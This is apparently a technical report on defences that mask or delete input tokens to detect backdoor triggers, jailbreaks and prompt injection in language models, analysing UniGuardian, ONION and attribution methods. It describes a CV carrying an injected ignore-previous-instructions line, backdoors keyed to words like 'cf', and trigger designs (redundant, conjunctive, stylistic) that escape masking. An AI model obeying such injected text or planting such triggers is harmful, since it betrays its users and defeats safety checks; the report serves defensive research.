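# The assumption that malicious intent sits in a few input tokens

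## What the assumption says and why defenders adopted it

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Developers train these models to be accurate and to refuse certain requests, but some inputs still make them give wrong answers or comply with requests they should refuse. One family of defences tries to find the parts of the input that cause these failures. These defences blank out, delete or scramble parts of the text, record how the output changes, and flag the parts with the largest effect. They can then block the input, or remove the flagged words and pass on the rest.

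These defences rest on the localization assumption that an attack's influence sits in a few input tokens, which a defender can find and remove. This is true of many attacks, but the assumption combines several claims. An attacker who makes any one of them false can weaken a defence that needs them all.

### Three attacks and who controls what

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built backdoors into a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. The model gave one review, which called a film "lifeless", a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding the letters "cf" to the sentence raised that to 100%. An attacker has to tamper with the model before the victim uses it, either by planting examples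 in the training data or by publishing altered weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to download. Later, the attacker also has to get the trigger into an input. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to give away the endings of detective novels. If a reader asks outright how a novel ends, the chatbot refuses. The reader then asks it to play a librarian writing a full catalogue entry for the same book, and it names the murderer. The attacker is the user, who can change only the prompt and not the model.

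Prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that diverts the model from its user's task. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system except through the CV. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include users who override an application's instructions themselves. The attack works because, as David C explains, a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the candidate's line.

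These attackers have different powers and different victims, but a defender who sees only the final input faces a similar problem each time. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) group backdoors, prompt injection and small adversarial edits under one name, "prompt trigger attacks". In their notation, a clean prompt *x* and a trigger *t* combine into a new prompt that produces the response the attacker wants. Masking a critical part of the trigger may bring back roughly the response to *x* alone, but they warn that masking part of a trigger does not guarantee disarming it.

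### Three claims in one assumption

The localization assumption comes apart into three claims, which it helps to name:

- Concentration: the harmful influence comes from a few tokens, a small share of the input.
- Removal: taking out a token that carries the influence disarms the attack, and the model returns to the answer it would otherwise have given.
- Contrast: taking out harmless tokens does not produce the same kind of change, whether they stand next to a trigger or in an input nobody has tampered with.

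Each can fail while the other two hold. Concentration fails, for example, if a backdoor fires only when the first letters of a message's twelve words spell a certain twelve-letter name. Deleting any word breaks the name, so removal holds. Deleting a word from an ordinary message has little effect, so contrast holds too. But the influence is spread over the whole message, so a defender who scores the words one by one gets twelve equally high scores, and no small group stands out. This is an extreme case of a conjunctive trigger, which works only when all its parts are present.

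Deleting one word at a time can fail to expose a redundant trigger, which has several parts, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose "cf" appears twice in a thirty-word review and one copy is enough. The influence sits in those two tokens, but deleting either one leaves the model's verdict unchanged because the other still works. Deleting the harmless words doesn't change the verdict either. A defender who tests one word at a time therefore gets the impression that no word matters much, even though deleting both copies would disarm the attack. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a similar problem in images, where suppressing a weaker trigger may change nothing if another trigger dominates the model's decision, so the weaker one goes unnoticed.

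Deleting a single "cf" disarms the attack, but deleting one word can also change the verdict on an honest review. If "not" is removed from "The plot is not good", the verdict flips from negative to positive. A test that looks for words with an outsized effect on the output will therefore flag "not" in the honest review just as it flags "cf" in the attacked one. A defence that then deletes "not" turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, even though there was no attack.

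Of the three, contrast is perhaps the easiest to forget, because some words in a sentence naturally matter more than others. Lin and colleagues concede that masking words critical to the task can change a model's behaviour on a clean prompt too, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy concede the same about masking regions of an image. In *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), a map of the image regions that most influenced a face-recognition model covered the person's face as well as the attacker's patch, as expected, since the model uses faces to identify people.

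Different uses of a defence depend on different claims. Someone who only wants to raise an alarm can tolerate imperfect removal, but without contrast the alarm goes off on honest inputs. Someone who wants to clean the input and still answer it needs removal to work. Concentration makes cleaning practical, since a review is still a review after losing two words but may not be after losing half its text.

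### How defenders measure influence and success

Masking means replacing chosen tokens with a blank symbol and running the model again to see how the output changes. Deletion is the variant that takes the tokens out altogether. Deletion can disrupt the meaning of what remains, which is why Lin and colleagues chose to mask. If a defender masks or deletes each token in turn and scores it by the change in output, the procedure is a leave-one-out test. In symbols, the score of token *i* is

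score(*i*) = *p*(*y* given the whole input) − *p*(*y* given the input without token *i*),

where *y* is the output the model gave at first and *p* is the probability the model assigns to it. For the "lifeless" review, *y* is "positive", and the score of "cf" is 100% minus 0.10%, or 99.9 percentage points. It is hard to imagine a clearer signal, and figures like this go a long way towards explaining the appeal of the method.

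The leave-one-out score is one kind of attribution score, a number estimating how much a single token contributed to an output. Other kinds avoid rerunning the model for every token by using gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if one part of the input shifted slightly. For images, the scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map, that highlights the most influential regions. All such scores are estimates, and two methods can disagree about the same token.

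Perplexity needs no attack and no suspect output. It measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model. To compute it for a text of *n* tokens, one takes the model's probability for each token given the tokens before it, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* given the earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose has low perplexity. A stray "cf" in the middle of a sentence raises it, and ONION, an early filter for trigger words, relies on that increase. Perplexity measures how unusual text is, not how harmful, so a typing error raises it too.

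Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a backdoored classifier as the probability that an input carrying the trigger receives the label the attacker chose. Kurita and colleagues count only inputs that did not already belong to that class, so when the attacker's label is "positive", reviews that were already positive are excluded.

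The number of successful jailbreaks depends on how success is defined. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed earlier work in counting an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This test is easy to run but rather crude. It counts a rambling, useless reply as a success if the reply avoids the listed phrases. Because "illegal" is on the list, a reply that gives the forbidden help but mentions that the act is illegal counts as a failure. Success rates from papers with different rules are not directly comparable.

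The usual measure for detectors is the auROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Lin and colleagues point out that if a detector gives only yes-or-no answers, the auROC is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless inputs it lets through.

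Because real attacks are rare, a detector with a high auROC can still raise many false alarms for each attack it catches. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs. Its auROC as a yes-or-no test is 0.925, but only 9 of the about 509 inputs it flags are attacks.

### Why the assumption was reasonable

The assumption came to text from images, where it roughly described the known attacks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. Their definition of a trigger was much broader than their examples, covering any secret property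 of the input that the attacker might choose. But other researchers copied the sticker, and Abbasi and colleagues still rank patches among the most widely studied triggers in computer vision.

Image defences then assumed that triggers would be small, like the sticker. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), one of the best-known early methods assumed that the trigger overwrites a small, local area of the picture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explained the unstated intuition behind such methods. Forcing a clean model into a chosen error takes a patch that is large relative to the image, while a backdoor trigger can be small, so a small patch that causes the error is evidence of tampering. Chou and colleagues stated their assumption more openly. They reasoned that because the attack is small and localized,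 one can hope to recover the true class by running the model on a part of the image that doesn't contain it.

The assumption also had a practical appeal, because a defender who can only tell that something is wrong has to reject the whole input, and that is not always possible. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it. The car cannot discard the image and wait for a better one. If the defender knows where the sticker is, software can cut it out, fill the gap with plausible background and classify the result. Doan and colleagues found that cutting without filling could lower the model's performance by as much as 10%. The same reasoning applies to text, where a recruiter would much rather delete one line from a CV than reject the candidate, or every candidate whose CV looks odd.

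The early attacks on language models seemed to fit this assumption. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used a computer search to find short strings that would push an untampered model towards a chosen output when added to any input. One word was enough for classifiers, and four for a model that writes text. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, such triggers cut accuracy on the "follows" cases from 89.94% to 0.55%. The strings also looked like nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example "zoning tapping fiennes" and observes that simple heuristics can easily detect such strings. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to chatbots, with machine-optimized suffixes that an attacker could attach to many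 different forbidden requests.

Backdoor researchers also chose short, odd triggers, but for different reasons. Kurita and colleagues used five strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. They chose rare words because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and expose it, and because the victim's own later training would probably overwrite what the model had learned about a common word. In the sentiment task, the attack made the model classify essentially every negative review as positive, and the trigger's position in the sentence made almost no difference. So the founding example for text, like the sticker, could be removed to recover the original input.

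Both of those reasons explain why a trigger should be rare, but neither requires it to be small. NIST also states in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in the model's normal environment, or users will become suspicious. A rare word is a simple way to meet this requirement, but an unusual writing style or a combination of common words that seldom occur together would also meet it. Early attackers didn't need these more elaborate triggers because hardly anyone was checking inputs for strange words.

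Even the early experiments did not all fit the "cf" example. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into short film reviews, but three into the longer texts of a toxicity task and thirty into emails averaging 328 words, so deleting one trigger word from such an email would leave twenty-nine. They also built a backdoor triggered by the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, which flipped the model's classification of every negative review in the test. A company name is still a single removable word, but it does not look like a typing error. The researchers predicted that triggers made of several words would require more sophisticated defences.

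By 2026, image attackers were using more than small, localized triggers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list triggers that are blended into the whole picture, scattered across it, or different for each picture. Research on text focused on localized triggers for longer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) still describes a backdoored language model as one that behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input.

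## What masking tokens can and cannot reveal

UniGuardian, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, is a good worked example because it applies one masking test to backdoors, prompt injection and small adversarial edits. It needs no training and no advance knowledge of the attack. It resembles a leave-one-out test, except that it hides several randomly chosen words at a time. The chance that it disarms a trigger can be calculated, and depends on how many of the trigger's words must be hidden together. Detecting a trigger is easier than disarming it, and the experimental results are better than this calculation suggests.

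### How UniGuardian scores a prompt

The procedure compares the model's original answer with its reactions to damaged copies of the prompt.

1. The model answers the prompt as usual. UniGuardian keeps this base output, which is *k* tokens long, and the logits behind it (the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities).
2. UniGuardian makes *n* copies of the prompt and replaces *m* randomly chosen words in each with a mask symbol.
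3. The model reads each copy followed by the base output, and UniGuardian records the logits it now gives at each position. The model doesn't write a new answer, so the two sets of logits line up token by token.
4. Each copy gets an uncertainty score, which is the average squared shift in the logits after a sigmoid function σ has squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1.
5. UniGuardian converts the *n* scores to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score.

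In symbols, the uncertainty score of copy *i* is

*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ ( σ(*L*(*i*, *j*)) − σ(*L*(*b*, *j*)) )²,

where the sum runs over the *k* output tokens, *L*(*i*, *j*) stands for the logits at token *j* given copy *i*, and *L*(*b*, *j*) for those given the full prompt.

By default, the number of copies, *n*, is twice the number of words in the prompt, and the number of words hidden in each copy, *m*, is the prompt's word count raised to the power 0.3. A prompt of 118 words, which the designers use as a typical length for prompt injection, gets 236 copies with 4 hidden words each, so each word is hidden in 8 copies on average. In the film review that "cf" turned positive, about 8 copies would lack "cf". The model's output for those copies would differ sharply from its original output, so they should stand out from the others.

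The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process 237 versions of the prompt instead of one. UniGuardian saves time by processing these versions while the model writes its answer. In one injection test on a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the time per prompt from 18.36 seconds to 7.31, though the extra computation remains. The method also needs the model's logits, which customers who receive only finished text don't have, so only the company running the model can use it.

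### What the guarantee requires

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Lin and colleagues defined a trigger so that removing any one of its words leaves a prompt that no longer activates the attack. Their Proposition 1 then compares two ways of taking a few words out of an attacked prompt *x*ᵗ. The set *S*ₜ includes at least one trigger word, and the set *S*ₓ includes none. Proposition 1 states that

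loss(*x*ᵗ without *S*ₜ) ≫ loss(*x*ᵗ without *S*ₓ),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the output the attacker wants. Hiding a trigger word should make that output much less likely, and hiding harmless words should make little difference.

The argument depends largely on the definition, which in effect makes every trigger conjunctive, meaning that all of its tokens must be present for it to work. A review containing "cf" twice, where one copy is enough, doesn't fit this definition.

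A later revision keeps the comparison, now for sets of equal size, but makes it depend on a separate assumption about the model's sensitivity. Write *F* for the loss as a function of the logits, *Z* for the logits on the full attacked prompt, and Δₜ and Δₓ for the changes in the logits when one masks *S*ₜ or *S*ₓ. The condition is that, for some positive margin γ,

⟨∇*F*(*Z*), Δₜ − Δₓ⟩ ≥ γ + (*H*/2)(‖Δₜ‖² + ‖Δₓ‖²).

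The left side uses the slope of the loss at *Z* to give a first-order estimate of how much more the trigger mask raises the loss than the harmless mask does. *H* limits how fast that slope can change, so the estimate of each loss is off by at most (*H*/2)‖Δ‖², and the squared terms on the right allow for these errors. If the condition holds, subtracting the harmless mask's loss from the trigger mask's loss therefore leaves a difference of at least γ.

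The revision acknowledges that training an attack to work well does not by itself make this condition true. A worse problem may be that the condition fails for very successful attacks. The slope of this loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the attacker's output, so the left side is tiny. The right side contains the square of the logit change, which is large when masking stops the attack. In a case like the "cf" review, where the model was 100% sure of the wrong answer, the condition seems unlikely to hold, even though hiding "cf" works. This doesn't count against the method, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it means the case for UniGuardian depends on its experiments.

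### How many words have to disappear together

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for tracing an output back to the passages that caused it. The paper uses the game theory terms "unanimity game" for the equivalent of a conjunctive trigger and "existence game" for the equivalent of a redundant one, with passages in place of words.

Conjunctive and redundant triggers are extreme cases of a threshold trigger, which fires when at least *t* of its *k* parts are present. To stop one from firing, a defender has to hide *k* − *t* + 1 parts in the same copy. A conjunctive trigger has *t* = *k*, so hiding one part is enough, while a redundant trigger has *t* = 1, so the defender has to hide all *k*. If any three of five parts can fire the trigger, the defender has to hide three.

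UniGuardian's default settings come from a calculation for the conjunctive case. If hiding any one trigger word disrupts the attack, and the prompt has *L* words, the chance that at least one copy disrupts it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*L*)ⁿᵏ.

For a single trigger word in a 118-word prompt, with *m* = 4 and *n* = 236, *P* is 0.9997. *P* rises with *k* because longer triggers give the defender more chances.

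The same settings are much less likely to hide two particular words in the same copy than to hide one. The chance that a given copy hides both is (4/118) × (3/117), or about 0.0009, so the chance that at least one of 236 copies does is only about 0.19. For three particular words, that chance is about 0.004. These last two figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in the UniGuardian paper.

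With a three-word trigger, much depends on the trigger's logic. The figures in this table are also original calculations, for the same prompt length and settings.

| Trigger words needed to fire | Words to hide in one copy | Chance that some copy disarms the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | over 0.9999 |
| Any two | 2 | 0.46 |
| Any one | 3 | 0.004 |

A defender could make more copies, but a 95% chance of hiding two given words together takes about 3,400 copies, and for three given words it takes about 200,000. Hiding more words in each copy takes far fewer copies. With 28 hidden words, about a quarter of the prompt, 236 copies would almost certainly hide a given pair together and would hide a given trio with probability 0.95. But hiding too many words can make detection worse. In UniGuardian's tests, detection improved at first as more words were hidden and then declined. UniGuardian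 attributes the decline to heavy masking distorting the prompt's meaning. Detection was best when the number of hidden words was the prompt length raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, or about 3 to 7 words out of 118.

### Single words and combinations

A leave-one-out test measures first-order effects, meaning the change from hiding one part while everything else stays in place. An interaction is an effect that depends on which other parts are present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own score credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, though "fails" is hardly positive on its own. The positive sentiment comes from the two words together, and hiding "never" alone turns the classification negative.

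One could also reverse the leave-one-out test by keeping a single part, hiding the rest and checking whether the output survives. Each test has a blind spot where the other works. For a trigger with two parts, and an output that either appears (1) or doesn't (0), the score each part receives is:

| Test | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one part | 1 | 0 |
| Keep only one part | 0 | 1 |
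| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value comes from game theory. One imagines adding the parts to an empty prompt in every possible order and averages the increase that a given part brings when it arrives. For part *i* among *n* parts, it is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *R* of other parts and *v* is the probability of the output when only those parts are present. It cannot distinguish the two kinds of trigger in the table, but it gives both of them a score. A trigger that needs any two of three parts defeats both simpler tests, since hiding one part leaves enough to fire and keeping one part does not. Its Shapley value is a third for each part.

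Wang and colleagues measured how often these methods fail on long documents, averaging roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, which they cut into 100-word passages. They injected the same instruction at five random places and asked each method for the five most responsible passages. With leave-one-out scores, only 17% to 21% of the chosen passages contained any of the attack, because four other copies remained whenever the test removed one. Keeping only one passage at a time raised this to between 94% and 98%. But when they split an attack into two passages that worked only together, this second method found just 14% of the malicious passages, while their own tool, which combines several tests including Shapley values, found 95%.

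Shapley values are slow to compute because the number of possible orders grows very quickly, so in practice only a sample of orders is used. On one of the datasets, Wang and colleagues needed 1,876 seconds per document to get good results with ordinary sampling. Their tool, which tests groups of passages and discards the unpromising ones, took 404 seconds. Keeping only one passage at a time took about 4 seconds. Several minutes per document is fine for investigating an attack afterwards, but too slow for checking every message before the model replies.

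Kang and colleagues search for interactions more cleverly. They choose which words to hide using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so that each important combination leaves a recognizable pattern across the outputs. This works because usually only a few combinations matter, and they tend to be small. Across three datasets, their method predicted a model's behaviour on masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. For a 118-word prompt, though, their settings require roughly 26,000 runs of the model, compared with 236 for UniGuardian. They also set the method up for combinations of up to about five parts, which covers most of what they see in ordinary text. An attacker can use more, as in the backdoor that needed the first letters of twelve words.

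Methods that use less compute don't measure the effects of combinations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, to estimate the effect of removing a source. These weights reflect only first-order effects, meaning those of each source on its own.

UniGuardian gives interactions between words as a reason for hiding several at once rather than one at a time. With the default settings, this helps only a little. A 118-word prompt contains 6,903 pairs of words, and a copy with 4 words hidden covers 6 of them. The 236 copies can therefore test at most about a fifth of the pairs. By this reasoning, UniGuardian should miss most redundant triggers.

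### A redundant trigger that masking found anyway

UniGuardian detected the one attack its designers tried in which either of two trigger words was enough. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to apologize instead of answering whenever a prompt contained "cf" or "bb". A third of the attacked prompts contained only "cf", a third only "bb", and a third both, and the test prompts had the same mix. If UniGuardian caught every prompt with one trigger word and guessed on those with both, its auROC would be ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.5, or about 0.83. An occasional masked copy would hide both words, raising this to perhaps 0.86.

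UniGuardian actually scored 0.995 on film reviews, 0.998 on open-ended questions and 0.984 on text messages. Even on the text messages, it must have scored at least 0.95 on prompts with both trigger words, assuming it made no mistakes on prompts with only one.

The likely explanation is that the logits can shift without changing the answer. Suppose the model gives its apology a probability of 99.9% when both words are present and 98% when only one is. It apologizes either way, so hiding "cf" doesn't stop the attack. But the odds of an apology fall from 999:1 to 49:1, and the logits shift accordingly. If hiding an ordinary word barely shifts them, the copies without "cf" still stand out. Masking can therefore reveal part of a trigger even when the user would see no change in the answer.

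Other experiments also suggest that real triggers can work partially. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The full name worked 86.8% of the time, "James" alone 42.7% and "Bond" alone 40.8%, against an error rate of about 20% without any trigger. The trigger is neither conjunctive nor redundant, because each word raises the success rate and the two together raise it further. Training on several similar names as well made each word less dependent on the other, and "James" alone then worked up to 70.9% of the time. These figures are shares of prompts, not probabilities within one prompt, but they suggest that removing one word usually weakens a trigger, whether or not the final answer changes.

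Some triggers are closer to the pure types. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger phrase "tell me seriously" succeeded 99.23% of the time, while "seriously" alone succeeded 20.94% of the time. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that fires only when all its trigger words, which are spread over different parts of the prompt, are present. The defender has the advantage against both triggers according to UniGuardian's arithmetic.

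The z-score also helps with weak signals. Imagine that the copies without either trigger word shift by some small amount and all the others by nothing. About 16 of the 236 copies would lack "cf" or "bb", and their z-score would be √(220/16), or about 3.7, however small the shift was. What counts is how a copy compares with the other copies of the same prompt. (The published description of this step can't be complete, because an ordinary z-score over 236 copies cannot exceed about 15 and the designers report suspicion scores above 4,000 for some backdoored prompts. They presumably measure the spread in some other way, but the score would still be relative.)

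How clearly masking reveals a trigger can depend on the attack. If a model gives the same apology to every triggered prompt, its output depends little on the rest of the text, so masking harmless words barely changes it and the trigger is easy to see. A backdoor that gave a subtly wrong answer to each question would have to depend on the question too, so its trigger might stand out less. The UniGuardian experiments didn't include any backdoors of this kind.

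The result also doesn't automatically extend to triggers with more parts. UniGuardian tried three or more trigger words but left them out of the evaluation because accuracy on mathematical problems fell from about 68% to below 56%, which it judged too damaging for a practical attack. Sivapiromrat and colleagues, however, put three separate triggers into one model and found no rise in its ordinary error rate. Their task was simpler, and they poisoned only about 3% of the data for each trigger, compared with half of the training data in UniGuardian. The damage in UniGuardian may have come from the heavy poisoning rather than the number of triggers.

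The leave-one-out test that did badly on five copies of an injected instruction is a counterexample, because it also used probabilities and so had a graded signal. Its choices were perhaps three to six times better than random, which suggests that the signal existed but was faint. Five copies leave more spares than two. The task was also harder, since it required picking out particular passages from a hundred or more, while UniGuardian's auROC measures only whether a prompt as a whole looks suspicious. It would be useful to know how UniGuardian's score falls as the number of spare copies rises from one to, say, the thirty that Kurita and colleagues put into each email.

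### Results on other attacks

UniGuardian did much better on backdoors than on most attacks against models nobody had tampered with.

| Attack | Size of victim models (parameters) | UniGuardian's auROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger "cf" | 8 billion | 0.936 to 0.999 |
| Backdoor with the trigger "I watched 3D movies" | 8 billion | 0.960 to 0.998 |
| Backdoor with "cf" or "bb" | 8 billion | 0.984 to 0.998 |
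| Prompt injection, five datasets | 3 to 70 billion | 0.749 to 0.895 |
| Misleading tags such as "#Disappointed" | 32 and 70 billion | 0.753 to 0.812 |
| Requests reworded by AdvPrompter | 8 billion | 0.669 |
| Human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench | 3 to 70 billion | 0.962 to 0.993 |

The four-word trigger is a fluent phrase, and ONION, which looks for unlikely words, scored below 0.5 on it. Masking has an advantage here because it depends on the model's reaction to the trigger, not on the trigger looking strange. Backdoor training makes that reaction unusually sharp.

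An injected instruction probably produces a weaker signal because it works through ordinary language. A model can often follow a sentence with one word missing, so hiding a word may have little effect. UniGuardian still had the highest auROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. SmoothLLM, which perturbs prompts at random, scored highest in two of the others, and a language model asked to judge the prompt scored highest in one.

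All of these scores exclude failed attacks. UniGuardian kept an attacked prompt only if the victim model had produced the intended output, generally as judged by another language model. This is a defensible choice, since an instruction that the model ignores does no harm. It also favors a method that measures a trigger's influence, because every attack left in the test had enough influence to succeed. The scores therefore don't measure the share of all attack attempts that UniGuardian would detect. Comparing models is also risky, because an injection that fooled the 3-billion-parameter model but not the 70-billion one counts only in the smaller model's test.

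### Words that matter in honest prompts

Besides having too little effect on some attacks, masking can have too much effect on harmless prompts, because it also picks out the words that the user's task depends on.

In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues stated that hiding one small set of words from a clean prompt should have about the same effect on the loss as hiding another. In the later revision, they call this an intuition that holds when the masks preserve the task, and add that it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Hiding "not" in "The plot is not good", for example, does not preserve the task.

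The z-score can make this worse by making a clean prompt look more suspicious than an attacked one. In a simple model of a clean 118-word prompt where one word alone decides the answer, about 8 copies lack that word, and their z-score is √(228/8), or 5.3. The z-score for the two-word trigger in the earlier example was only 3.7, because 16 copies stood out instead of 8.

In ordinary prompts, many words usually matter a little, so the scores spread out and no masked copy scores far above the rest. The test prompts probably encouraged this by asking for a comprehensive analysis or a step-by-step answer, which lets many words affect the output. Short factual questions and yes-or-no classifications would be a harder test of the false alarm rate. In a separate experiment on mathematical problems, where the numbers matter a great deal, UniGuardian scored 0.934 on the smaller model and 0.959 on the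 larger. The UniGuardian paper treats that result as evidence that attacked prompts score higher overall, not that every harmless word matters less than a trigger.

Anyone deploying the method also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. The most accurate thresholds were about 4.0 and 4.3 for two models on one set of jailbreaks, but 7.0 and 6.0 for the same models on film reviews with misleading tags. The designers found these values on the test data and warn that they are not universal. They suggest collecting typical harmless prompts and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, exceeds it. That would control false alarms as long as later prompts resembled the sample. But it wouldn't measure how many attacks get through, and with an auROC of about 0.77 on injections, the number could be large.

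### Rewritten prompts and human jailbreaks

The lowest score in the table was on prompts from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to reword forbidden requests until the target model complies. It might, for example, present a harmful request as material for a safety lecture. The attack works through the framing of the whole request rather than through a few words. UniGuardian scored 0.669 on these prompts. A language model that read the prompt and the reply and judged whether to allow the prompt scored 0.812, probably because the dangerous subject was still obvious.

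HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots, includes jailbreaks that people wrote in ordinary language. On these, UniGuardian had an auROC between 0.962 and 0.993, compared with about 0.55 for the judging model. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that masking can detect attacks without an artificial trigger. But auROC measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs, and the description of this experiment does not specify which harmless inputs were used.

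That omission matters because UniGuardian makes more copies of longer prompts and reports the highest score among them. The highest of 2,000 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 50 even if both prompts are harmless. Jailbreaks are often long, and UniGuardian's own calculations use 1,235 words as a typical length. If the harmless prompts were short questions, length alone could account for part of the gap. The forbidden request may also take up only a sentence in a long role-play, so that hiding a key noun changes the whole reply. The score would then reflect the importance of the request rather than the trick that made the model comply, and a harmless request inside an equally long story might look just as suspicious. A comparison with harmless role-play prompts of similar length would help to settle this.

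UniGuardian's designers write that it needs a trigger with a noticeable local effect and was not designed for attacks that rewrite an entire prompt in another style. They recommend combining it with content-moderation models such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, or with a check on the model's output. On the AdvPrompter prompts, however, those moderation models scored between 0.50 and 0.55, little better than guessing. They may do better when the content is openly harmful, but a backdoor triggered by style can sit in an innocent message. If a model misbehaves whenever a message sounds like scripture, hiding 4 of the message's 118 words leaves the trigger in place.

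## Filters that look for backdoor trigger words

UniGuardian belongs to an older family of defences. Around 2020, researchers began building filters for text classifiers solely to catch a backdoor's trigger words in incoming text. Some of these filters check whether each word fits its sentence, some alter the text and record how the output changes, and some use the suspect model's gradients and attention to find the words behind its decision.

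### Deleting words that do not fit

The best-known filter never consults the suspect model. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, delete each word in turn and use a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure whether the text becomes more fluent. The score of word *i* is

*f*(*i*) = *p*(0) − *p*(*i*),

where *p*(0) is the perplexity of the full text and *p*(*i*) the perplexity without that word. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

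Suppose a backdoored model reads the review "The film was cf dull" as positive. With invented but plausible perplexities, ONION's calculation would go like this:

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The film was cf dull | 600 | |
| The | film was cf dull | 680 | −80 |
| film | The was cf dull | 900 | −300 |
| was | The film cf dull | 750 | −150 |
| cf | The film was dull | 90 | 510 |
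| dull | The film was cf | 560 | 40 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf" and the classifier receives "The film was dull". With a threshold of 0, it also deletes "dull", so the classifier receives only "The film was". Researchers have used both kinds of threshold. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) ran ONION with a threshold of 0. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the lowest threshold that lowered accuracy on clean text by no more than 2%.

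ONION relies on concentration and removal, and on a version of contrast in which harmless words fit their surroundings. It also needs the trigger to make the text less fluent, which the localization assumption does not require. Redundant triggers pose no special problem for ONION, because each "cf" makes the sentence less fluent whether or not another is there. However, it struggles with triggers that are fluent. When He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMBERT*, inserted the sentence "I watched this movie" into film reviews as a trigger, 99.8% of attacks still worked after ONION had filtered the text.

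Long texts are also a problem, because perplexity averages over all tokens and one odd word matters less as the text grows. Suppose a language model gives an inserted word a probability of about 1 in 160,000, and the text has a perplexity of 50 without it. Deleting the word lowers the perplexity by about 23 if the text has 20 other words, but by less than 2 if it has 230. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that ONION cut attack success by an average of 45 percentage points on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words, but by only 0.14 points on IMDb reviews, which average 231.

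The choice of language model matters too. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code, to look for triggers in programs.

### Disturbing the text and watching the output

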